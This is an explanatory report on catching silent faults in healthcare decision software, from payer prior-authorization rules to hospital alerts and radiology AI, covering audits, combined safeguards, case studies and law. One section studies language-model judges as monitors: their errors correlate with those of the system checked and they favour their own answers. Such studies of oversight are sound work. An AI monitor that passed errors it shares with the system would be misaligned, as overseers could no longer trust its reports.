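Clinicians often apply the same written criteria differently. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into the three risk classes of a European cardiology guideline. Their agreement with the reference answers, measured by kappa (κ), ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An audit by the clinician who scored 0.15 would have reflected that clinician's errors more than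 the software's.

Kappa is calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ measures agreement between auditors after correcting for chance. This correction matters in audits because errors are rare, which makes raw agreement look high. If two auditors each mark five of 200 cases as wrong but have only two of these in common, they give the same verdict on 97% of cases. Chance alone would produce about 95% agreement, so κ is only 0.38.

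Even a careful auditor can greatly overstate a low error rate. If 1% of unflagged decisions are wrong and the auditor also marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong, the measured rate is about 3%. A second auditor should therefore check every suspected error, along with a random sample of the cases the first auditor passed. Checking only the suspected errors would remove false positives but would not find errors the first auditor missed.

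In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method at Mayo Clinic to check an AI assistant's answers to surgical patients. Two physicians classified each answer without seeing each other's verdicts. They discussed any disagreement, and a third physician joined when necessary. Having a second physician read every answer doubles the reading time, so a payer might reserve this method for high-risk cases.

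Like reviewers of flagged cases, auditors should judge each case before they see the software's decision, but that decision can be hard to hide. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* had experts rate answers to guideline questions without telling them which models had been able to look up the guidelines. A planned check found that the experts could still tell, so the paper based its conclusions on measures that didn't depend on the experts. A payer can run a similar check by adding cases that staff decided to the sample and asking auditors to guess which cases the software decided.

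### How often to audit

Large audits measure the error rate better, but frequent small ones find faults sooner. Suppose a payer can audit 720 cases a year and a new fault affects 1% of requests. A single yearly audit will almost certainly include an affected case, but on average it takes place six months after the fault began. A monthly audit of 60 cases has a 45% chance of including one, so finding one takes about two audits on average. The payer can still combine the 12 monthly samples to estimate the error rate for the year.

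A known change calls for an extra audit. If a payer has just cut its physiotherapy requirement from six weeks to four, only about five of 60 random requests will have four or five weeks of physiotherapy and so be affected by the change. Auditors can instead take all 60 from this group, which will quickly show whether the new rule works.

### Language models as auditors

Audits are small mainly because people read slowly. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which a language model rated each summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. At 22 seconds each, a model could read all 8,880 unflagged requests in about 54 hours.

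Two recent studies found that models agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other on some questions, but less well on others. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a model with two eye doctors, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared one with mental health clinicians. All the figures below correct for chance agreement, but the studies used different statistics.

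| What they judged | Model and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers about eye problems | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Completeness of the same answers | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Safety of chatbots' responses to suicide risk | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Collaco and colleagues provide the closest example of an audit in real use. Their model classified 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and the surgical assistant, and agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of them (κ = 0.85). It still passed about 10% of the answers that the physicians considered wrong (35 of 357) and rejected 50 of the 928 correct answers, half of them because they were incomplete or not specific enough.

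With those error rates, such a model would be useful for finding errors in the payer example but poor at counting them. If 60 of the 8,880 unflagged decisions are wrong, the model would mark about 54 of them, along with about 475 correct ones. Staff could read these 529 cases in 106 hours and find most of the errors. But counting every marked case as an error would give an error rate of 6%, when the true rate is 0.7%. Correcting for false alarms doesn't help much, because the 95% interval for their rate (3.9% to 6.8%) corresponds to between 344 and 600 false alarms, a spread several times the number of real errors.

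A less favourable study from a German university hospital, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), tested six models that hospitals can run on their own computers. Even a model chosen for its close match to the experts rated 57.2% of cases differently from them and tended to overrate accuracy. In a separate test on letters to cancer patients, the models found between 13% and 90% of the errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The version that found 90% also raised many false alarms. Detailed definitions of each criterion moved all the models' ratings further from the experts', so a payer can't assume that longer instructions will make a model a better auditor.

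The two studies used different tasks as well as different models. Collaco and colleagues gave their model a fixed sequence of decisions and approved clinical texts to check against, while many of the German ratings concerned qualities such as brevity. Checking a request against written criteria is closer to Collaco and colleagues' task. Older and smaller models can do much worse. In *CLExEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini passed nearly half of the answers that experts had agreed were failures.

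### Errors that the auditor and the system share

The main objection to using language models as auditors is that they may make the same mistakes as the system they check. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model may give high scores to another GPT model's text because neither can recognise certain errors. The audit would then report good accuracy on cases the system got wrong.

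*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports this concern with evidence from general tests. It compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model was used as the judge, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

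Models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked those same answers, by 1.22 places on average. Better answers can't explain the difference, because the rankings compared are of the same answers.

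Choosing a judge from another company may reduce this bias but won't remove it. In the German study, all the models favoured AI-written text, and several favoured it more strongly than the model that had written it. Pakull and colleagues attribute this to a shared preference for the style of AI text.

A panel of models helps less than the same number of independent judges would, because the models' errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate. By a standard formula for averages, ten judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers before relying on a panel's votes.

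The auditor and the system can also rely on the same faulty document. In the Mayo Clinic study, the assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge's main evidence included the passages the assistant had retrieved. The judge could also consult a separate collection of approved texts, but Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that overlap between the two sources may have caused shared errors. If a payer's library still contains the six-week physiotherapy policy, a judge that reads the same library will confirm every decision based on it.

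A payer can test for this by giving the judge past requests that the old and new policies decide differently, each paired with the old policy's answer. A judge that passes many of these answers is using the old policy. People also need to read a random sample of what the judge passes. In the payer example, the judge would pass about 8,350 unflagged decisions. If people read 299 of these at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 84 of the 8,350 are wrong.

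## Combining the safeguards

Hospitals and payers need several safeguards, and they gain most from combining ones that miss different faults. A monthly audit can find an outdated rule that triggers no alarm, but it will probably miss a four-day failure of an outside service. A daily count of alerts detects that failure quickly, though it misses the outdated rule.

### What each safeguard catches, and how soon

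The times in this table are rough estimates, because nobody has timed the five safeguards against each other on the same faults.

| Fault | Controlled updates | Anomaly detection | Outcome tracking | Staffed review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy changes but the rule doesn't | Before the change takes effect | Usually misses it | Weeks or months, if patients appeal | Days, if the requests reach a reviewer | Next audit |
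| Another department changes a code | Beforehand, if the department gives notice | Days, or over a year if old codes stay in use | Weeks or months | Days, if the requests reach a reviewer | Next audit |
| An outside service stops responding | Can't prevent it | Hours or days | Usually too late | Same day, if cases arrive incomplete | Misses a short failure |
| An analyst edits the wrong rule | Before release, by replay | Days, if the count changes a lot | Weeks or months | Days, for flagged cases | Next audit |
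| A code list is wrong from the first day | Before release, in silent mode | Misses it without an outside comparison | Weeks or months | Days, for flagged cases | First audit |
| The mix of patients shifts | Can't prevent it | Weeks | When outcomes arrive | Low-confidence cases only | Needs a large sample |
| A vendor replaces a language model | Before the switch, if the vendor announces it | Next day, with fixed test requests | Weeks or months | Flagged cases only | Next audit |
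| The software misreads one note | Can't prevent it | Misses it | Only on appeal | Before the decision, if flagged | Estimates how common such errors are |

The column on staffed review is too optimistic for hospital reminders, because a reminder that never appears leaves no case to review. This is one reason Wright and colleagues found missing alerts particularly hard to detect. A hospital has to rely more on alert counts and on audits that include patients who got no alert.

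An organization can replace these estimates with its own figures by recording what caused each fault, when it began, how it affected the alerts and how someone discovered it. Wright and colleagues sorted their 68 malfunctions under the same four headings.

### An outdated rule and a broken code

Suppose a payer receives 10,000 requests a month, or about 500 each working day. Its software approves 80% and sends 20% to reviewers. For several services, the policy requires six weeks of prior treatment. On 1 July the payer changes that requirement, but nobody updates the rule in the software. The change affects 4% of requests, or 400 a month.

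If the payer has loosened the requirement to four weeks, the affected requests are those with four or five weeks of treatment. The software still sends them to reviewers, as it did in June. Its referral rate stays at 20%, so a chart of its inputs or outputs triggers no alarm. Reviewers who know the new policy approve all 400 requests, but the patients wait needlessly and the reviews, at 12 minutes each, take 80 hours a month.

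A chart of the reviewers' decisions would reveal this fault. Suppose they approved half of the 2,000 referrals in June and 1,400, or 70%, in July. The July rate is far outside the control limits of about 47% and 53%. An audit could miss the fault because all the final decisions are correct, so auditors have to check the software's answer as well as the reviewer's.

If the reviewers still use the old handbook, they refuse the 400 requests and their approval rate doesn't change either. The payer then learns of the error mainly from patients' appeals. If one in ten patients appeals, the payer receives about 40 appeals a month over the same criterion, probably weeks after the refusals.

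Now suppose the payer has tightened the requirement to eight weeks. The software approves 400 requests a month with only six or seven weeks of treatment. These requests bypass the reviewers, and nobody appeals an approval. Once the fault has begun, an audit is the safeguard most likely to find it. If auditors read a random 60 of the month's 10,000 decisions, the probability that they include at least one of the 400 is

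1 − 0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 91%

Two monthly audits raise the chance of finding the fault to 99%. If auditors notice only 80% of the errors they read, the chance of finding it in the first audit falls to 86%. If they check the cases against the software's own copy of the criteria, that chance falls to zero.

Even if the payer audits at the end of July, it will already have made 400 wrong approvals. A payer that audits once a year would make about 2,400 on average before the next audit.

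A broken drug code produces a different pattern. Suppose the policy stays the same, but the pharmacy system gives a new number to a drug that counts as prior treatment. Out of 500 requests each working day, the software now refers 30 that it used to approve, which raises the referral rate from 20% to 26%. At that volume, the control limits are about 15% and 25%, so the chance of an alarm is about 64% on the first day and 87% within two days. A count of codes that the ruleset doesn't recognise would show the new number as soon as a request contained it. An audit of 60 cases would very probably include an affected request too, but perhaps a month later.

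The alarm works here because the new code changes what the software receives and does, which the policy change did not.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose three safeguards catch 75%, 50% and 50% of faults. If they miss faults independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, so together they catch about 94%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the rule, the reviewers' handbook and the auditors' checklist may all come from the same copy of the policy. If that copy is out of date, the wrong answer will pass all three checks. Suppose this happens with one fault in five, and the safeguards work as before on the rest. Together they then catch 0.8 × 94%, or about 75%, of faults, which is no more than the best of them was supposed to catch alone.

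The payer could add a fourth safeguard that catches half of the faults it is able to detect. Its value depends on whether it relies on the same copy:

| Safeguards | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 94% |
| Three, with one fault in five hidden from all of them | 75% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that uses the same copy of the policy | 77.5% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that uses the published policy | 87.5% |

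However many safeguards the payer adds, it can't catch more than 80% of faults while they all use the same copy.

The exact loss depends on how the payer measured the original rates. If the 75%, 50% and 50% already include the faults that all three safeguards miss, each safeguard must catch a higher share of the remaining faults, and the combined rate is 79%. The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, because the true size of any shared blind spot is unknown.

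Safeguards can share data or staff as well as a policy, so one problem can affect several of them. If a monitoring program reads its drug codes from the same table as the rule, an error in that table will make both pick out the wrong patients. Two checks that depend on one analyst both stop when that analyst is on leave.

A payer can estimate how many errors two checks miss by running both on the same cases. Suppose reviewers find 40 wrong decisions, auditors who don't see the reviewers' results find 30, and 20 are on both lists. If the two checks are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 errors. The two groups found 50 of these, so they missed about 10. But if both groups rely on the same outdated policy, they can miss the same errors, and the real total may be much higher.

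Planting faults in the system, just as planted cases are used to test reviewers, is a better way to find problems that more than one safeguard would miss. Staff can load an old policy into a test copy of the system, run its decisions through each safeguard and record which safeguards flag them.

### Who owns an alarm

*AI in Long-Term Care* (2026) argues that a valid alert gives little protection if nobody is responsible for responding to it. It also lists "responsibility without authority" among the ways a response can fail. An alarm therefore needs a named person who can stop the rule, a deputy, and a time limit after which the alarm passes to someone more senior. If the hospital bought the software, it also has to agree with the vendor on who monitors what. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) recommends settling this as part of the purchase.

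The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows what can happen without an owner. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed the decision support in the VA's new Oracle record system. The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), interviewed VA experts and mapped who controls each part of the system and what feedback they get. They then worked out how a missing, late or mistaken action could harm a patient.

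The VA had about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. Spending one hour a year on each rule would take 4,000 hours, more than half the working time of four people. They learned of faults mainly through tickets that clinicians chose to submit. Data on overrides and firing rates existed, but no group was responsible for monitoring them.

No one owned the clinical content of the rules either. Many groups assumed the health IT team did, but that team didn't consider it part of its job. Nobody tracked changes to the guidelines behind the rules. In one scenario that Thomas and colleagues describe, a rule becomes outdated because a clinical council has no list of which of its rules came from a guideline, so it doesn't request an update when that guideline changes. The VA had recorded the reasons for each rule during approval, but nothing linked those records to the live rules.

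About a third of the rules came from the vendor, and some were several versions behind. VA staff wrote extra rules to fill gaps in the vendor's, but later vendor updates could conflict with these additions. A companion report, MIT's *A Safety Management System for Health* (2025), warns that a safety change in one part of a system can affect the others, so separate teams have to coordinate.

An owner also has to settle conflicts that no monitoring can resolve. One VA rule automatically updates the weight that doctors use to calculate doses, and it runs as designed both on hospital wards and in cancer care. Ward staff value it because doctors often forget to enter the weight. But cancer doctors need a fixed weight for a course of chemotherapy. If the rule updates the weight after an unrelated clinic visit, the treatment plan becomes inaccurate and staff have to review it by hand.

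This kind of analysis identifies weaknesses but doesn't measure how many faults they cause. But the dependence on users' reports isn't unique to the VA. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an interview study in an Australian health district, informatics staff said that investigations often depended on clinicians reporting possible errors to them.

### Finding the cause

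An expert group at the MHRA, the UK regulator, proposes a staged search for the cause of drift, described in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026). Staff first check whether performance has worsened. They then look for changes in the patients or in how equipment measures them, and finally for changes in the labels or in the definition of a correct answer.

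The second stage can reveal a cause outside the AI. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system that began recalling three times as many women for further tests. A software update to the X-ray equipment had altered the images, though the model hadn't changed.

For a payer's rules, it makes sense to reverse the order and compare the rule's edition date with that of the published policy first. This takes minutes, while measuring performance can take months, and the results can mislead if the labels come from reviewers who use the old policy.

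If the policy hasn't changed, staff can narrow the search by date and place. An abrupt change on one day suggests a release, a new code or a failed connection, while a fault confined to one clinic suggests a local cause. Staff can then trace one affected request by hand from the original document to the decision, looking for the first step where the data or the answer is wrong.

Several causes can operate at once, for instance when a sepsis model's alerts change both the tests doctors order and the outcomes. Rotalinti and colleagues say the problem of working out how much each cause contributes is still unsolved.

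### Stopping the fault

The response should depend on how fast the fault is growing and how much harm it can do. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for a warning and a higher one for action. Staff can express either threshold as a fall in a performance measure or as the number of patients whose care would differ. The number of patients works better for an outdated rule, since even a 4% loss of accuracy for one payer may mean that 400 patients a month get the wrong answer.

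| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| A new release is faulty and the previous version still follows current policy | Roll back to the previous version |
| The policy has changed but the rule hasn't | Have staff decide the affected requests until a new rule is ready |
| The cause is unknown and wrong answers could do serious harm | Suspend the system's automatic decisions and investigate urgently |
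| A decline is slow and small | Watch it more closely and plan an update |

The MHRA group gives similar examples for the last two rows: a sudden, large drift in a diagnosis or triage system may justify suspending it, while a gradual, small drift in a screening system may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. The group classes a new clinical guideline as an abrupt change, the kind that can take effect within days or weeks.

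The payer has to know in advance how much manual review it can handle. In the example with the tightened requirement, suspending all automatic approvals would send 8,000 more requests a month to reviewers. That is 1,600 hours of work, or about 12 extra reviewers at 130 hours each. Once staff know the cause, they can send reviewers only the 400 requests with six or seven weeks of treatment, which would take 80 hours to review.

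Suspending a hospital reminder creates a different risk, because doctors may keep relying on it. Staff need to tell doctors it's off and, for an important check, give someone a daily list of the patients the reminder would have covered.

Sometimes a system can safely continue with its last working version. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (2026) describes an example from the MiWaves trial, in which an algorithm updated its decision rules every day. During one update, the computer ran out of memory and the algorithm crashed. Because the system hadn't marked the update as successful, it restarted with the earlier rules, and the update succeeded the following day. Those rules were only a day old, but after a policy change the same fallback would restore the outdated rule.

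Staff should retest a system before switching it back on if the cause of the problem or the repair could have affected its answers. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends retesting after changes to scanners, tissue stains, workflow or software, and treats retraining as an option only after staff have investigated the cause. Retraining too early can do harm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI after its development, describes a study in which monitoring could avoid harmful retraining by accounting for how care prompted by a model had changed outcomes.

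### Correcting past decisions

After the repair, staff have to find the patients the fault affected. They use the version number and date stored with each decision to establish when the fault began and ended. Then they run the corrected ruleset on every request from that period and list the ones where the answer changes. A person should check the list, because the corrected rule may still use facts that the software misread.

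Waiting for appeals would miss most of the patients who were wrongly refused. Suppose the payer loosened its requirement, but the reviewers kept using the old handbook for three months and wrongly refused 1,200 requests. If one patient in ten appealed and all of them won, 1,080 wrong refusals would remain. The payer needs to reopen these itself, starting with the patients for whom delay is most dangerous, and ask the doctors whether each patient still needs the same care.

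Wrong approvals are harder to undo because a patient may already have had the treatment or arranged time off work for it. A payer might honour the approvals it has issued and apply the corrected rule only to new requests.

When a reminder fails to appear, the hospital needs a list of patients who still need the care that the reminder should have prompted. Researchers at the Brigham estimated that 9,774 amiodarone alerts were missing, but that total doesn't identify the patients affected. A search for patients who have taken the drug for over a year without a recent thyroid test would give doctors a list of people to follow up.

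Diagnosing a fault depends on records that are often not kept for long enough. At the VA, the detailed logs that staff use to diagnose a faulty rule are available for only 30 days. If a monthly audit finds a fault that began 31 days earlier, the logs from the fault's first day are no longer available. But good records can be simple. In a trial called Oralytics, staff noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The AI was working correctly, but another program had sent out blank schedules before all the data arrived. The team fixed the fault on the next business day and recorded which participants and decisions it had affected.

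The people who maintain the rules also need to hear what investigators find. The VA's health IT team told Thomas and colleagues that it received no feedback from the hospital system's investigations of harmful events, even when a rule had caused one. Once the team knows the cause, it can add the failed case to the tests for every later release and search for other rules with the same weakness.

### Seventeen radiology algorithms at Mayo Clinic

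Mayo Clinic's radiology department combines several of these safeguards. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the department monitors 17 algorithms that its own staff developed. Most outline organs or other structures on scans, and others process images, for instance by removing noise. Monitoring began in earnest in spring 2024.

| When | What staff or software check |
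|---|---|
| Daily | Software emails IT staff about crashes or high memory use, and users report errors |
| Weekly | Run counts, failures and changes in the images or patients |
| Yearly | All the year's data on each algorithm, with feedback from its users |

The weekly checks use control charts and the statistical tests for drift described earlier. The software also raises an alert when a new scanner model appears in the data or a measurement falls outside its previous range.

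People look at the output of every algorithm, but the department doesn't always record what they decide. Imaging specialists correct the outlines from four algorithms before doctors use them. For another four, radiologists can accept the result, reject it or send it back for correction. For the remaining nine, the system doesn't record a formal verdict, so staff depend on users to report wrong results.

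The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. The first, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped because someone had changed the description attached to the scans and the routing software no longer recognised them. While staff repaired the routing, the IT team ran the algorithm by hand whenever radiology asked. The second, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had lost access to its images because of changes to the technical systems. Mayo retired it because another model could do the job.

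These counts have to be separate for each algorithm. The 17 algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total, but one that measures body composition accounts for about 78% of those runs. The nerve-fibre algorithm averages 29 runs a week, so if it stopped running, the total would fall by 0.3%. Three other algorithms run only three or four times a week, so each has about a 2% to 5% chance of no runs in a given week even when everything works.

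A fault that developed gradually took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024, but the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%. Specialists reported individual failures, but each looked different. It was only when the yearly review pooled them that staff could see that most involved scans from a new type of CT scanner.

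The cause was not the scanner itself but the very large, thin-slice images it often produced, which the algorithm couldn't process. Staff changed the routing to exclude such images and began work on a new model. Without the AI's outline, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to finish a case instead of 19. The algorithm had often run for over an hour on the large images before failing, so specialists could have finished the work by hand in that time.

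Monitoring also revealed a user error. Radiologists' responses to the body composition results rose sharply one week because a new user was accepting them by mistake while looking for kidney-stone results. Accepted results can enter a patient's record, so the team explained the error to the user and improved its training materials.

According to Cook and colleagues, radiologists often had to tell the team about missing results before 2024, and the team now finds many such problems itself. Cook and colleagues run the programme they describe, and they don't report the total staff time or how many faults monitoring missed. The programme's clearest successes are in detecting algorithms that stopped or crashed, which is easier than detecting a plausible but wrong outline. A normal run count doesn't prove that anyone uses the results, because the software processes many scans automatically.

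### Screening 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic

A separate Mayo programme looked for alerts that interrupted staff too often. Mayo's hospital record system logged about 51 million alert events between January and June 2023. Most were passive or never appeared on screen, but 3.7 million interrupted someone, about 20,000 a day. Al Wahsh and colleagues had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts to screen, too many to investigate one by one.

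The simpler of two methods ranked alerts by how often users overrode them and looked for trends where the frequency at least doubled or halved. The other first divided the overrides by hospital, type of staff and department. Both found the same trends. The second method took more steps, but it also showed where the overrides occurred and that nurses accounted for most of them.

Of the 11 alerts that accounted for nearly half of all overrides, eight had stable counts and three had risen sharply. The team showed the results to an existing panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, which discussed the most overridden alerts in one session. The panel attributed four of the eight stable alerts to regulatory requirements, which limit what a hospital can do about them even if staff override them more than 85% of the time. It linked the others to poor design or overlapping work,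 such as a reminder that reaches a doctor before the pharmacist has finished checking the patient's drugs.

Counts had shown a rise in three alerts, but the panel didn't recognise one of them, the alert for mismatched infection precautions. The team needed people who knew the work to explain the rise, so it held one discussion with technical staff and another with clinicians and managers. These pointed to the changes in masking policy and nursing described earlier.

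The core team had five members: a doctor, a nurse, two analysts and a trainee in clinical informatics. They met every two weeks and used Mayo's existing reporting tools. Al Wahsh and colleagues don't give the total hours. A one-hour session with 30 experts would take 30 hours of staff time. That averages about 1.2 minutes for each of the 1,500 alerts, but the panel looked closely at only a few of them.

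Because the screening started from alerts that users had seen and overridden, it was poorly suited to finding missing alerts. An alert that had stopped before January 2023 would not have appeared in the data. The radiology programme's weekly counts can detect such a stop, so a hospital would benefit from using both approaches.

The screening also found that it was unclear which clinician was responsible for an alert in the long run. People who requested a new alert only had to report on its value within three months of its launch. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommend giving each alert a continuing owner. They didn't study whether their changes reduced overrides in the long term or improved patients' health.

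### Comparisons that are still missing

Neither Mayo study had a comparison group, and research elsewhere adds little evidence. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies that met their criteria, including the one on Mayo's radiology algorithms. Only a few followed systems in live use, and much of the evidence came from radiology. The review excluded purely administrative AI, so it contains little evidence about payers.

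Some of the programmes combined several safeguards. One had consultants give second readings, tracked returning patients, investigated the causes of errors and compared software versions. But El Arab and colleagues found few studies that test monitoring systems or ways of responding to alarms as interventions.

No study has compared the five safeguards on the same set of faults or measured how often two safeguards miss the same fault. It is also unknown whether a hospital with a fixed budget would prevent more harm by auditing more cases, hiring more reviewers or giving each rule an owner. Hospitals about to introduce monitoring could help answer these questions by starting at different, randomly chosen times and planting the same faults in test copies of their systems.

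## Legal duties and current practice

The law requires some of these safeguards, depending on who runs the software and whether it counts as a medical device. Device makers have the most detailed duties. US hospitals have few, and the rules for payers mostly govern who may deny a request.

### What medical-device law covers

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes much of the software in this field from the definition of a medical device. Administrative software is exempt, including programs that process claims or determine eligibility for benefits, so device law generally doesn't cover a payer's prior authorization rules. Software that gives clinicians recommendations is also exempt if it doesn't analyse images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

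Most of the hospital reminders described earlier would probably qualify for the exemption, because a doctor can check whether a patient takes amiodarone and when the last thyroid test was. A predictive model that shows only a risk score is harder to exempt. Nobody seems to know how many of the models in US hospitals are devices, and MedTech Dive notes that a 2025 national study of these models did not establish the number.

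Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. Both duties begin when someone notices a problem, so an unnoticed failure can continue for years without a report.

The reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the MAUDE reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Many fields were empty, and the information in others was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also lacked information on whether the patients in a model's training data resembled those it was used on.

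A low number of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may cause less harm, but their faults may also be harder to notice than a broken pump.

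Few manufacturers use the change control plans described earlier. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported one.

Several US agencies each oversee part of hospitals' use of AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the federal rules and found no single body responsible for a hospital's AI from approval through everyday use. It proposes making monitoring after deployment mandatory.

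### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to plan and carry out surveillance of their products and to report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that Conteh and colleagues say includes most medical AI. The Act covers both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

A hospital that deploys a high-risk system will have to monitor how it operates, tell the provider about risks and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. By comparison, the VA keeps its detailed logs for 30 days. The high-risk list also includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, so some public payers will have the same duties.

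None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an if-then alert can fall outside the Act, though it may still be a medical device.

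The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, device makers have had stricter surveillance duties since June 2025, including writing a surveillance plan and reporting serious incidents faster. NHS guidance for hospitals emphasises clinical validation, transparency and continued monitoring.

### State laws on automated denials

US law on payers' software focuses on denials. MACPAC counted seven states that had passed laws on automation in prior authorization by December 2025, and six of them require a person to review every full or partial denial. The table combines MACPAC's list with details from KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

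| State | Software covered | Human review of denials | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | AI only | Yes | None listed |
| California | AI and if-then rules | Yes | Periodic accuracy checks; audit on request |
| Illinois | AI and if-then rules | Yes | Automated denials must use accredited criteria |
| Indiana | Not stated | No | Plans publish approval and denial figures |
| Maryland | AI only | Yes | Quarterly accuracy checks; audit on request |
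| Nebraska | AI only | Yes | Audit on request; yearly figures on requests and denials |
| Texas | AI and if-then rules | Yes | Audit on request |

The number has since grown to at least ten states, counting MACPAC's seven and three more described by KFF: Alabama, Utah and Washington. KFF's map of state laws, current to 28 April 2026, also covers claims review. Alabama requires insurers that use AI to consider each patient's own history, Utah requires them to disclose the use of AI, and Washington requires them to apply it fairly.

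Human review can stop a wrong denial if the reviewer notices the error. It doesn't prevent the software from wrongly approving requests, or from sending a reviewer requests it should have approved. Of the seven states, only California and Maryland require regular accuracy checks that could find these faults. Even a quarterly check can leave a fault in place for three months, which would mean up to 1,200 wrong approvals in the earlier example of a tightened physiotherapy requirement.

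The difference in the software covered also matters, because a law limited to AI leaves out if-then rules. Most of the documented silent failures in hospitals involved such rules, and MACPAC found that they are the most common form of automation in Medicaid prior authorization.

By early April 2026, at least 25 states had also issued guidance to insurers based on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The bulletin directs insurers to adopt written policies and controls for AI, and confirms that regulators can request the results of validation, testing and continuing audits. However, regulators have to request these results and need staff who can interpret them.

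State laws also do not cover a large group of patients. Many private employers pay for their workers' care directly instead of buying insurance, and a federal law called ERISA exempts these self-funded plans from most state insurance rules. Most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not yet explained what this means for AI. The department has sued a large claims administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk without judging each one, and the case ended in a settlement that created a fund for the affected patients.

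Congress could also weaken the state laws. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed national AI standards that would override state laws it considers cumbersome but leave general consumer protection laws in place. KFF says it is unclear whether the federal government can override state protections in this area.

### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

Medicare Advantage has the most specific federal rules. Under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, a health professional must review every denial based on medical necessity. Plans may use AI to help make a decision, but they can't deny care solely because of a prediction. They must base the decision on the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes.

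Under the guidance, plans also may not use AI to shift coverage criteria over time or to apply unpublished internal criteria. Suppose a plan's policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy, and the plan retrains a model every quarter on its reviewers' decisions. If reviewers often refuse patients with exactly six weeks because their notes are incomplete, the model may learn to mark anyone with less than seven weeks as a likely denial. The criterion has then shifted, although nobody changed the policy. The plan can test for this by giving each new version of the model the same invented requests, with complete notes and six weeks of treatment.

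An outdated rule arguably breaks the same guidance, since the old requirement is no longer part of the plan's public criteria.

Medicaid has less guidance. The rules for managed care plans require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny care. This implies a human, but doesn't expressly forbid a tool from denying a request. Fee-for-service programmes, which states run directly, have no equivalent rule. MACPAC made four recommendations to fill these gaps, and all 17 commissioners who voted on 7 May 2026 supported each one.

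| Who would act | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| CMS, through guidance | Make clear that a qualified person must authorise every full or partial denial in managed care |
| CMS, through regulation | Apply the same requirement to fee-for-service programmes |
| CMS, through guidance | Show states how to use existing reviews and reports to oversee plans' automation |
| State agencies, through contracts | Require plans to disclose their automation and how they test and oversee it |

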